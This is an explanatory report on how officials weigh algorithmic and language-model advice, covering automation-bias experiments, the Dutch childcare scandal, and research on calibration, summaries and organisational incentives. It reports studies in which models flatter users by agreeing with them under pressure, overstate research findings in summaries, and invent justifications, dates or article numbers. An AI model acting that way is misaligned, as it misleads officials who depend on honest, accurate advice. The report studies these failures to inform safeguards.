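The scores always conflicted with the written assessments. The teachers' scores were 4, 6 and 8, but the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written assessment, and in the version with the strongest conflict she had the best. A participant who dismissed her was therefore following the score over the written evidence.

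The comparison with consultants matters because people might follow any number that seems to come from an expert, whether or not an algorithm produced it. If people defer more to machines, more of them should follow the score when they think it came from an algorithm than when they think it came from a consultant. The odds ratio in the table compares the two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference.

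| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the consultants | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | 0.96 (0.58 to 1.58) |
| 2, March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.16 (0.75 to 1.80) |
| 3, February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 0.54 (0.34 to 0.83) |

In all three experiments, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment, whoever had supposedly produced the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc combined the two groups of citizens and found that 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% the consultants. The interval for that comparison, 0.77 to 1.48, means that if 10.5% of people follow consultants, roughly 8 to 15% would follow an algorithm. The result rules out a strong automation bias in this task, but not a mild one. The civil servants were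 significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants.

### Why so few people followed the score

Earlier studies found automation bias among users of automated systems in aviation and health care. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these users had learned to trust the systems because they usually worked, whereas most of their own participants knew little about what algorithms could do. They warn that civil servants may become more deferential as they get used to good tools.

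The design also made it easy to overrule the score. Participants had only three teachers to consider, and the contrary evidence was in the same table, in plain words. People with automation bias often fail to look for contrary evidence, but these participants didn't have to look for it. The result is therefore most reassuring for a leader who sees her staff's view next to the tool's. It is less relevant to a contracting officer who would have to open the file to find out why a "munchable" label is wrong.

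The experiment also can't show whether participants chose the right teacher to dismiss, because the teachers were fictional. If the scores had really been 95% accurate, most participants would have ignored fairly good advice. An agency whose staff distrust every tool would avoid some of the tools' mistakes, but its staff would make more mistakes of their own.

Other research has found more deference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It adds that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The Dutch experiments are consistent with this, since they tested one task with an interface that clearly displayed the disagreement.

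### A Moroccan surname

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people accept advice selectively. For half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname. For the rest, the teacher's surname was "El Amrani", which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes. The researchers repeated this test with the civil servants, and both times analysed only participants of Dutch descent. The table shows how many followed the low score.

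| Group | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 792 citizens | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 792 citizens | Both combined | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Both combined | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Citizens were more willing to act on the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (odds ratio 1.50, 95% interval 0.95 to 2.40). This result is fairly weak. It is based on about 47 of 383 people in one group and 35 of 409 in the other, and is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Such a test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance. When they removed people who had not read the task properly, the difference shrank and was no longer significant.

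Most of the difference also came from participants who thought they were reading consultants' scores. Among those who thought the scores came from an algorithm, the surname changed the result by only one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the opposite, because an algorithm might give people a neutral-looking excuse for a prejudice they already had. The contrast could be due to chance, and the experiment was too small to settle it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people use advice selectively than that they do so with algorithms in particular.

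### The childcare benefits scandal

Before the researchers could repeat the test with civil servants, a similar case brought down the Dutch government. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm that included nationality among its criteria for deciding which childcare benefit claims looked risky. Officials then checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask the families for more information. They wrongly accused many families of fraud, mostly those with dual nationality, and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some families went bankrupt or broke up under the strain. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory.

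Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch system had people examine each flagged case before the authorities demanded money. These checks did not protect the families, because the officials seem to have shared the software's bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider the scandal an example of selective adherence, but they do not report how often officials rejected flags for families of different origins.

A parliamentary report on the scandal, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January. The survey of civil servants opened on 2 February. A third of participants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms.

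These civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the low score if she had a Moroccan surname, the reverse of what the citizens had done. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. The scandal probably also explains some of their distrust of the algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

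Two other explanations are possible. Professional training may help civil servants resist prejudice, though earlier research has found discrimination among trained officials too. Or they may have given the answer that looked best because a panel with government links had invited them, even though it promised anonymity. The data can't separate these explanations, because all the citizens answered before the scandal peaked and all the civil servants answered after it. The civil servants were also older than the Dutch civil service as a whole, and only 28.5% were women. If the scandal did make them more careful, nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

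### Confident wording and long answers

Unlike a bare score such as 4 out of 10, a language model's answer comes with an explanation, which can make a wrong answer look right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 301 American participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

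The researchers also measured each model's own confidence, using the probability it assigned to its answer. Chatbot users don't normally see this number. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If someone is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and only 60 are correct, she is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The participants were much worse calibrated than the models and were mostly overconfident on the multiple-choice questions.

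Steyvers and colleagues' participants also had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, they had more confidence in the correct one 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78% of the time. The models therefore produced useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their standard explanations did not convey it.

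In a further experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". Participants trusted the more confident wording more. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones (a median of 115 words against 34 for GPT-3.5), although length did not help them judge the answers. Across all three models, people picked out correct answers about equally often with long explanations (54%) and with only the answer and its certainty (57%).

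When the wording of answers matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better calibrated and better at spotting doubtful answers. The researchers simulated this match by selecting cases in which the two had happened to agree. Participants did not answer more questions correctly, however, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In an agency, a warning that an answer is doubtful would be most useful if it reached a toxicologist who could look up the study.

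This research used older models and laypeople, and its questions had known answers, which regulatory disputes often lack. The results still suggest that an administrator shouldn't judge how well founded a summary is by its length or tone.

### When following the machine was better

Accepting an answer is a mistake only if the person could have done better without it. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They got 51% of the questions right with GPT-3.5's help and 45% with PaLM2's. In earlier research that Steyvers and colleagues cite, people without specialist knowledge got 35% right on similar questions. That research involved different people and questions, so the gain is uncertain, but the advice probably helped.

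When participants rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. Overruling the model therefore made their results slightly worse, although the models were wrong about half the time overall.

An appointee with no training in toxicology is in a similar position when she overrules a tool on a toxicological question. She may do better to accept its answer than to trust her instinct. Her toxicologist, however, can compare the answer with evidence the model may have misread. Telling everyone to distrust machines therefore won't fix the cases in which officials ignored their experts.

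### Models that agree with the user

Selective adherence takes some effort when advice is unwelcome, because the reader has to find a reason to reject it. She doesn't need one if the model agrees with her. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its users sycophancy. It seems to come partly from training, in which developers reward models for answers that people prefer. *PARROT* (2025) reports that Sharma and colleagues studied about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that an answer was about 6% more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's beliefs.

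The most detailed recent test with human participants is in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026). Naveed and Fain compared the normal behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with its behaviour under different standing instructions. One instruction was to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and another was to validate the user even at the expense of the facts. The table shows two of their tests. In the second, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a different answer to a factual question.

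| Instruction | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement first | 89.5% | 8.7% |

The model was thus fairly agreeable even without instructions to be. An agency could probably improve its chatbot with a standing instruction to put accuracy first, but users might like it less. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. The fourth version was a milder form of the flattering one. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one.

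The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds, but with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a moderate effect. People who talked to the accurate version were more likely to become less confident in their opinion than those who used the ordinary model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A leader could therefore keep the same policy after using a chatbot but become more certain of it, and a researcher who counted only changes of opinion would miss this.

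*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged an opinion independently with how they answered a user who held it. A model that had partly agreed with the opinion often endorsed it fully or took no position when answering the user, but one that had disagreed rarely or never switched to agreement.

In the solvent example, a model would probably still contradict an administrator who claimed the solvent was harmless at any dose. But it might well agree with her that the threshold curve is the better choice, because the data don't settle that question. She and her staff are most likely to disagree about unsettled questions like this, and those are the questions on which she most needs to hear opposing arguments.

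### Summaries that overstate the research

In the experiments so far, readers could have avoided the mistake by treating the advice more carefully. That is much harder if a summary leaves out a study's limits. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries from 10 models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

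They checked whether a summary turned a result about the people in the study into a statement about people in general, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one abstract, researchers reported that two specific doses of a diabetes drug had controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by calling the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". That claim was much broader than the evidence, and the summary left out the length of the trial.

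The researchers also varied the prompt. One asked only for a summary, another asked the model to work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained at least one of the broad statements. Only 20 of the original abstracts did.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
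| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Across the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad statement compared with the simple prompt. Claude was the exception, and its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, but they did not test this. They also did not test Gemini, which the FDA's Elsa now uses.

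Human experts did better at the same task. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with ones that specialists had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad statement. The ratio between the shares of summaries is smaller than that. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries were too broad, about 68% of the models' would be. Press officers might have done worse than the specialists, because they have more reason to exaggerate.

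The measure is strict, and some of the changes it counts are harmless. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" when summarising a link between weight-loss surgery and less cancer, and few readers would decide differently because of it. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Their percentages therefore overstate how often a summary would mislead an official. The loss of doses, time limits and study populations is more serious, because regulators often argue about those details.

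This kind of error can favour either side. "The solvent causes liver cancer" overstates a study of workers exposed to 10 ppm, and "the solvent is safe at low doses" overstates a small study that found no harm. Either summary could also hide the choice of assumptions. If a summary includes the toxicologists' view that proportional harm is more likely but omits their caveat about a threshold, the administrator doesn't learn that she has a defensible choice to make. If it includes only the caveat, she may think the evidence is evenly balanced.

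One practical remedy is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. At the lowest temperature, the odds of a broad statement were 76% lower than at a typical one. Staff often can't change this setting in an ordinary chat window, but an agency that builds its own tool can.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's test with 2026 models, so the current rate of overstatement is unknown. Research on related tasks suggests that newer models still make mistakes. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports a test in which recent versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi wrote an abstract for the paper itself, which was too new to be in their training data. The researchers checked each claim against the paper and catalogued the errors.

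*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes two further problems that other teams found that year. When Wu and colleagues asked three models to find articles on a topic, the models missed more than 60% of the relevant ones. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI tools changed the meaning of texts even when told only to correct the grammar. An official who asks a model to polish a toxicologist's paragraph could thus end up with something like the edited finding without meaning to change anything.

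A model can also invent the reasons for a decision. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested whether six models could infer the most likely official justification for each of 15 proposed Romanian laws from a description of it. Each model answered five times per law, and another language model compared the 450 answers with the real justifications. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above 4.6 out of 5 for overall similarity. The models did well on routine laws, such as those implementing a European directive, but for politically unusual proposals they wrote plausible reasons that the sponsors had not given.

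This is not surprising, because the prompt had asked the models to guess. Scores given by a language model are also an imperfect measure. But an aide who asks Gemini to justify a rule is making a similar request. The better models were most convincing in their general arguments and less reliable on specifics. Claude Haiku scored 4.45 for covering the real arguments and 4.09 for factual accuracy, and it sometimes made up article numbers or dates.

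### From volunteers to political appointees

The Dutch volunteers had nothing to gain from dismissing a particular teacher, whereas an appointee has a goal. Justin Fox of DOGE, for example, went through humanities grants that staff had already cleared because he hoped to find more to cancel. The volunteers also could not ask for a second score, but an official with a chatbot can reword the question until she likes the answer. Both differences suggest that appointees would use advice more selectively than the volunteers did. However, the Dutch experiments tested an ethnic stereotype, and a wish to deregulate may not affect how people use advice in the same way.

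The closest evidence from real decisions comes from American judges. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study by Stevenson of criminal cases in Kentucky, which in 2011 made judges consult an algorithm's risk score before deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial. Judges released more people at first, but within a few years the increase had almost disappeared, which suggests that they followed the tool less over time. They were also more likely to override a low-risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Judges know things about a defendant that the records don't contain, so prejudice may not explain the whole difference.

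Appointees can also consult staff, such as an agency toxicologist, whereas Steyvers and colleagues' participants had nobody to ask. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, notes that ministers can now ask a language model about a topic as well as commission advice from an official. It thinks this could help them challenge officials constructively, or leave them too attached to superficial talking points. The Dutch results suggest that much depends on whether the minister sees both answers together. If the model's answer comes first and the official never learns of it, the official cannot point out any mistakes in it.

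*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to attend to. The paper adds that a language model's fluent explanations make its advice more credible than a bare score would be. An appointee with ten minutes to read a summary between meetings is in a worse position to check advice than a volunteer with three teachers to compare.

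Public responsibility could make officials either more or less careful about relying on machine advice. A minister who expects questions in parliament has a reason to check it, and the Dutch civil servants became noticeably warier after a scandal forced a government out of office. But people who will be held responsible also have a reason to blame the machine. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc discuss the idea that automation acts as a "moral buffer", because people feel less responsible when a machine seems to be in charge. Government lawyers in the humanities grants case tried to use ChatGPT that way when they blamed it for sorting the grants. Volunteers who answer anonymously can't lose office or face a court, so these experiments give little indication of which effect is stronger.

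Research on how officials use language models is only beginning. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how generative AI affects performance in complex public-sector work. *GenAI* examines what kinds of AI-made evidence summaries Italian policymakers would want. Neither study was designed to test whether a leader with a known goal accepts a misleading answer. Researchers could test this by giving appointees a summary with a deliberate error that, for half of them, favours a policy they have already announced. They could tell some appointees that a model wrote the summary and others that their staff did, then record who notices the error and who asks to see the original study.

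## Why organisations reward confident answers

In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, volunteers trusted confident wording more than hesitant wording, although they gained nothing by doing so. Officials have stronger reasons to prefer a confident answer, because it is easier to pass on, defend and use as protection from blame. Social scientists described these reasons long before agencies used chatbots, and most of them apply to answers from software as well as from people.

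### How doubts disappear on the way up

James March and Herbert Simon explained one reason, which they called uncertainty absorption, in *Organizations* (1958). Staff at each level of an organisation draw conclusions from the evidence and pass on these "inferences, instead of the evidence itself" (quoted in Hansen and Borch, 2021, *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*). In their example, completed survey questionnaires reach the rest of the organisation only as statistical tables. A manager can see whether the tables agree with each other, but not whether they match the questionnaires, so she has to rely on what she knows about the people who made the tables and their biases.

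Doubts can disappear from a report without anyone hiding them. Suppose one scientist is 80% sure that the solvent causes liver cancer in people, another is 80% sure that workers typically breathe 10 ppm, and an economist is 80% sure that small workshops can afford new fans. Their managers each report the likelier answer without the probability. The administrator reads three plain statements, but if the three judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 51%. She needs some of this condensing, because otherwise she would have to read the rat studies herself, but keeping "80% sure" in each statement would barely have lengthened the summary.

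An LLM summary can do in one step what used to take several levels of staff. After a year, an administrator may know that her toxicologist is cautious and can allow for it, but she doesn't know the model that well. Hansen and Borch noticed a similar problem in finance, where their team interviewed 182 people, 45 of whom worked with machine learning. They argue that these models reduce uncertainty about markets but add uncertainty about the models themselves, since even specialists can't fully explain how some of them reach a prediction. Traders find out fairly soon if a model loses money, but a regulator may wait decades for the cancers that would reveal a mistake.

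Doubts can also get lost when several AI programs pass information to each other. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) cites early research on such systems. A warning of uncertainty can grow, shrink or become distorted, depending on which program receives it and how much weight it carries when the answers are combined.

### Numbers for officials who need protection

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials adopt strict numerical rules mainly when outsiders distrust them. One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. In 1936 Congress required the benefits of federal flood projects to exceed their costs. The Corps had a good deal of freedom in calculating both until railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. Its engineers then wrote increasingly detailed rules.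 French state engineers also made economic calculations, but their elite training gave them a secure position, and they relied much more on their own judgement.

An appointee without scientific training is in a weak position when she overrules a toxicologist. It helps her to say "the model rated the evidence 3 out of 10", because that sounds less like a preference than "I don't find the evidence convincing".

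However, the Corps' numbers offered protection partly because critics could follow the rules and redo the sums. An LLM's rating may not come from a calculation that critics can repeat, and the same question may produce a different rating tomorrow. A published rule also restrains the official who uses it, because an engineer can't approve a senator's favourite dam if the costs clearly exceed the benefits. An official who can keep asking an LLM until he likes the rating doesn't face that restraint.

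### "Ranges are for cattle"

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, the economist Charles Manski (2011) examines why policy analysts claim more certainty than they have. According to Manski, analysts combine data with assumptions, so with the same data they can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which are harder to believe. He thinks they make these assumptions anyway because the public and politicians reward definite answers. He repeats a story, perhaps apocryphal, in which President Lyndon Johnson said "Ranges are for cattle" and demanded a single number from an economist who had given him a forecast as a range.

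Manski's main example is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what proposed laws would cost. In March 2010 its director wrote that President Obama's health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. His 25-page letter gave no margin of error. For the following decade he offered only a "broad range", and he told a congressman that a detailed projection would not be meaningful because people's health, insurance and medical care might change unpredictably. Manski points out that some of those changes could start soon after the law passed. After talking to CBO staff, Manski is confident that the director knew the $138 billion was a rough estimate but felt bound by the office's usual practice.

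Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, responded by estimating that the law would increase deficits by $562 billion. The two figures were $700 billion apart, and neither had a margin of error. Manski calls this "dueling certitudes". In the 1990s, researchers at RAND estimated that cutting American cocaine use by 1% would cost $34 million through treatment, but $783 million through efforts in the countries that produce it. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that intercepting cocaine in and near those countries could achieve the same cut for a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The White House drug policy director cited the RAND study to Congress, and the chairman of a House subcommittee cited the other. A National Research Council committee, which Manski chaired, found neither study a persuasive basis for policy.

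Politicians used to need a research institute to produce a confident scientific claim that supported their position. With an LLM, an aide can produce a plausible one in a minute by asking which assumptions would imply that a concentration of 5 ppm is safe. Manski uses the term "advocacy" for starting with a conclusion and looking for assumptions that lead to it.

His alternative is to show which assumption leads to which conclusion. He and Daniel Nagin did this with data on young offenders in Utah. Under the assumption that judges had chosen sentences to minimise reoffending, the data implied that sending every offender to a residential facility would lead to more crime than giving them all non-residential treatment. Under the assumption that judges had confined only the offenders they considered high-risk, the data implied the opposite. Without any assumption about the judges, the data supported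 only weak conclusions. For the solvent, the same approach would mean giving the administrator the results for both curves.

Manski reports two objections to ranges. Some analysts believe that politicians can't cope with them, but he replies that most ordinary people can give sensible probabilities when researchers ask. The stronger objection is that members of Congress are rivals, and rivals don't always reach a better outcome when they know more. If the CBO had published a range from a $300 billion saving to a $100 billion cost, each party might have quoted the end it preferred. Manski concedes that better information may not improve decisions, but sees no general reason to think that false certainty would. Manski (2019) reconsiders such rationales in *The lure of incredible certitude* and concludes that false certainty has at most limited appeal.

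British practice shows that governments can publish ranges. The Bank of England has published inflation forecasts with probabilities since 1996, and agencies that send legislation to Parliament must give upper and lower estimates of its costs and benefits. These practices don't prove that British decisions are better. Unqualified conclusions also have legitimate uses. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the European Food Safety Authority, tells scientists to leave out qualifications if a standard procedure requires a conclusion such as "no concern".

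A range also expresses only part of the uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* distinguishes uncertainty about a number from doubt about the evidence behind it. "Between 1 and 9 extra cancers per 1,000 workers" expresses uncertainty about the number, while "we have only one study of workers" expresses doubt about the evidence. An administrator who read only the range might think the evidence was better than it was.

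### Someone else to blame

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood described how politicians and officials avoid blame. They can present events favourably, make somebody else formally responsible, or follow a fixed procedure so that no decision seems to be theirs. When they give responsibility away, they also tend to lose the credit for any success.

Officials can blame a tool for a decision and also cite its use as evidence that they followed a procedure. Blaming a tool is safer than blaming a colleague, who may have kept emails and may testify. This defence failed in the humanities grants case, but most decisions never reach a judge.

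Officials also value definite answers because they help them avoid blame. If the administrator reads that the evidence supports a limit somewhere between 2 and 6 ppm, everyone can see that choosing 5 was her decision. If she reads that 5 ppm is safe, she can say that she followed the advice. Blame can also fall on more junior staff. If an engineer at the Department of Transportation has only half a day to validate an AI-drafted standard and doesn't notice that it lacks a hot-brake test, her name is on the validation, while the official who set the deadline may escape attention.

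### When adviser and leader want different things

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out mathematically how much a leader can learn from an adviser whose aims differ from hers. To apply their model to the solvent, suppose the administrator's ideal limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 ppm, and only the toxicologist knows what it is. The toxicologist always wants a limit 1 ppm stricter. Each dislikes a limit in proportion to the square of its distance from their own ideal.

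If the administrator believed any exact figure, the toxicologist would name one that was 1 ppm too low. The administrator would expect this and add 1 ppm, so the toxicologist would go lower still. Exact figures are therefore not credible. The toxicologist can credibly say only whether the administrator's ideal is below or above 7 ppm, and the administrator then picks the middle of that range, 3.5 or 8.5 ppm. If the ideal is exactly 7 ppm, the toxicologist wants 6, which is 2.5 away from both figures, so she gains nothing by lying.

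If the toxicologist wanted a limit only 0.3 ppm stricter than the administrator did, she could credibly distinguish four ranges. If the gap were 2.5 ppm or more, the administrator would learn nothing and set the limit at 5 ppm whatever the toxicologist said. The model assumes that the toxicologist loses nothing by lying and that the administrator can't check anything. A toxicologist who can show her data, or who would lose her reputation if she lied, can convey much more.

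A tool doesn't prefer a particular limit the way the toxicologist does, and in this example an accurate tool could give the administrator more information than the toxicologist can. But the people who set it up may have their own aims. If an aide writes the prompt, the answer looks neutral but still partly reflects the aide's input.

If she writes the prompt herself and the model tends to agree with her, it may give the same answer whatever the evidence. She then learns as little as she would from the adviser with the 2.5 ppm gap. She knows that adviser's advice is worthless, but the model's agreement may make her more confident.

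### Illustration 1: asking until the answer is yes

The administrator thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the solvent is harmless below 5 ppm. Suppose a tool supports this claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. An aide asks once and gets a supportive answer. By Bayes' rule, her belief should rise to

(0.30 × 0.8) / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.3) = 0.24 / 0.45 = 0.53

Now suppose the aide asks five times, gets independent answers, and tells her only that at least one was supportive. He was almost certain to get a supportive answer if the claim is true (1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997), but he was also likely to get one if it is false (1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83), so her belief in the claim should rise only to 0.34.

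| What the administrator learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, supportive | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| At least one of five supportive | 0.9997 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Exactly one of five supportive | 0.006 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Three of five supportive | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| All five supportive | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.98 |

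The aide can show her the same supportive page in every row. If she doesn't know about the other four queries, she will give the claim a probability of 0.53, but if all four went against it, she should give it 0.01.

Real queries are correlated, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If the five answers always matched, they would provide no more evidence than one, and her belief should be 0.53 whether she is told that at least one of the five supported the claim or that all five did. Real cases fall between identical and independent answers, so hiding queries is usually less misleading than the table suggests, and unanimous answers are weaker evidence. An aide who rewords the question to favour the claim makes a supportive answer more likely even if the claim is false, so that answer is weaker evidence than the first row suggests.

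### Illustration 2: the price of exaggeration

An adviser makes many predictions and is right 70% of the time. One way to score him is to take the probability he stated, subtract 1 if he was right or 0 if he was wrong, and square the difference. Lower scores are better. If he honestly states 70% each time, his expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

If he states 95%, it is

0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27

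Exaggeration therefore worsens his score by 0.06 per prediction on average, but only if somebody keeps score. Otherwise he gets the leader's attention without a penalty. Even with scoring, the penalty takes time to appear. He has a 70% chance of being right on any one prediction, and when he is right, the exaggerated 95% scores better than the honest 70%. After ten predictions, there is still a 15% chance that he has been wrong at most once. An appointee who stays for two years may never find out that he exaggerates.

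Most organisations seem not to track how accurate their assessments prove to be. According to *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020), uncertainty assessments usually play little serious part in decisions, so analysts have little motivation to make good ones. The White House task force had no obvious incentive to prefer a range of epidemic scenarios to the IHME model's single date for the peak.

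### Deadlines, inventories and usage counts

Federal policy now gives agencies reasons to use AI quickly and visibly. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21, directing agencies to remove barriers to AI and publish an inventory of their AI uses each year. OMB gave the largest agencies 180 days to publish a strategy. It also asked for plans to reach "maturity" goals, but did not set a quota for how often staff must use AI.

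As safeguards, M-25-21 also requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their effects and provide human oversight. But a use counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. One regional EPA office is testing generative AI that summarises public comments and drafts replies. National Law Review reports that EPA doesn't classify this use as high-impact because it isn't the principal basis for decisions. That may be correct if staff also read the comments, but an official who reads only the summary bases her view of the comments entirely on the AI's output.

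Inventories can also make activity look like progress. EPA's inventory for 2025 has 82 numbered items, including trials and retired tools. A scheduling assistant and the software that ranks studies for air quality standards each count as one item. An AI officer can therefore raise the total by adding more assistants, without improving any scientific work.

Counts of users also fail to show how carefully people check the AI's output. Suppose two FDA reviewers each use Elsa to produce a summary. One accepts it after six minutes. The other spends three hours checking it, finds that a trial is missing and discards it. Both count as users, and the first looks far more productive. Short deadlines also favour the first reviewer's approach. The Department of Transportation, for example, had a 30-day deadline for a complete draft, which its general counsel wanted to be "good enough".

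Targets can still be useful, because staff may ignore a good tool out of habit or fear for their jobs. An agency could balance them by also counting the errors that reviewers find. There is no public evidence on how much these pressures have affected scientific findings.

### The case for AI as a check on staff

AI could make a leader less dependent on staff who want a different policy. Caputo (2025) notes in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges, and that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people. His paper is a preliminary argument about using AI to govern AI, but the point applies to agencies too.

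Bail decisions are easier to test than toxicology judgements, because a court soon learns whether a released defendant comes back, while nobody will learn so quickly whether the administrator chose the right curve. Still, she could use a model to come up with useful questions for her staff, such as why they rejected the threshold curve for this solvent but accepted it for a similar one. Asking takes about ten minutes, and if they have no good answer, she has found either a mistake or a preference that they presented as a fact.

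AI could also partly reverse uncertainty absorption. A manager may leave a colleague's objection out of a briefing, but a leader who can use AI to search the whole file could ask which scientists disagreed, then read their original memos rather than trust the model's summary. When Scott Morrison signed the Robodebt proposal, his department's files contained a written warning that income averaging did not accord with the law, and a search might have found it if he had thought to ask.

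An AI search that shows a leader where staff disagree can also identify the dissenters. A scientist who has lost the right to appeal against dismissal may stop putting doubts in writing if she thinks an appointee's software will find them. The leader would then see no disagreement in the file. The benefit of such a search therefore depends partly on job protections that some supporters of AI want to remove.

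### Remedies and the evidence for them

Logging prompts addresses the problems of hidden queries and blame. A log of the whole session would show who wrote the question and whether the administrator is in the first or third row of the table. In the humanities grants case, Justin Fox's prompt helped the judge see who had set the criterion, but only after a lawsuit. Logs are little use if the agency deletes them after seven days or if nobody outside the official's office can read them. Officials may also move their questions to a private phone.

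Some agencies rely instead on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the output. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, calls this "an impoverished way to think about what agencies owe the public", as quoted in National Law Review. Caputo notes that courts can review an agency's reasons even when they can't judge the science, and logs would give them something to check. A model's own explanation is weaker evidence because it may not describe what produced the answer.

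Recording dissent keeps doubts from being lost. It worked fairly well in the Plan B dispute, where Congress's auditor used the reviewers' memoranda to reconstruct the 2004 decision. It failed in Robodebt because nobody attached the lawyers' objections to the document that Cabinet read. Each dissent should therefore stay attached to the recommendation until someone makes the decision.

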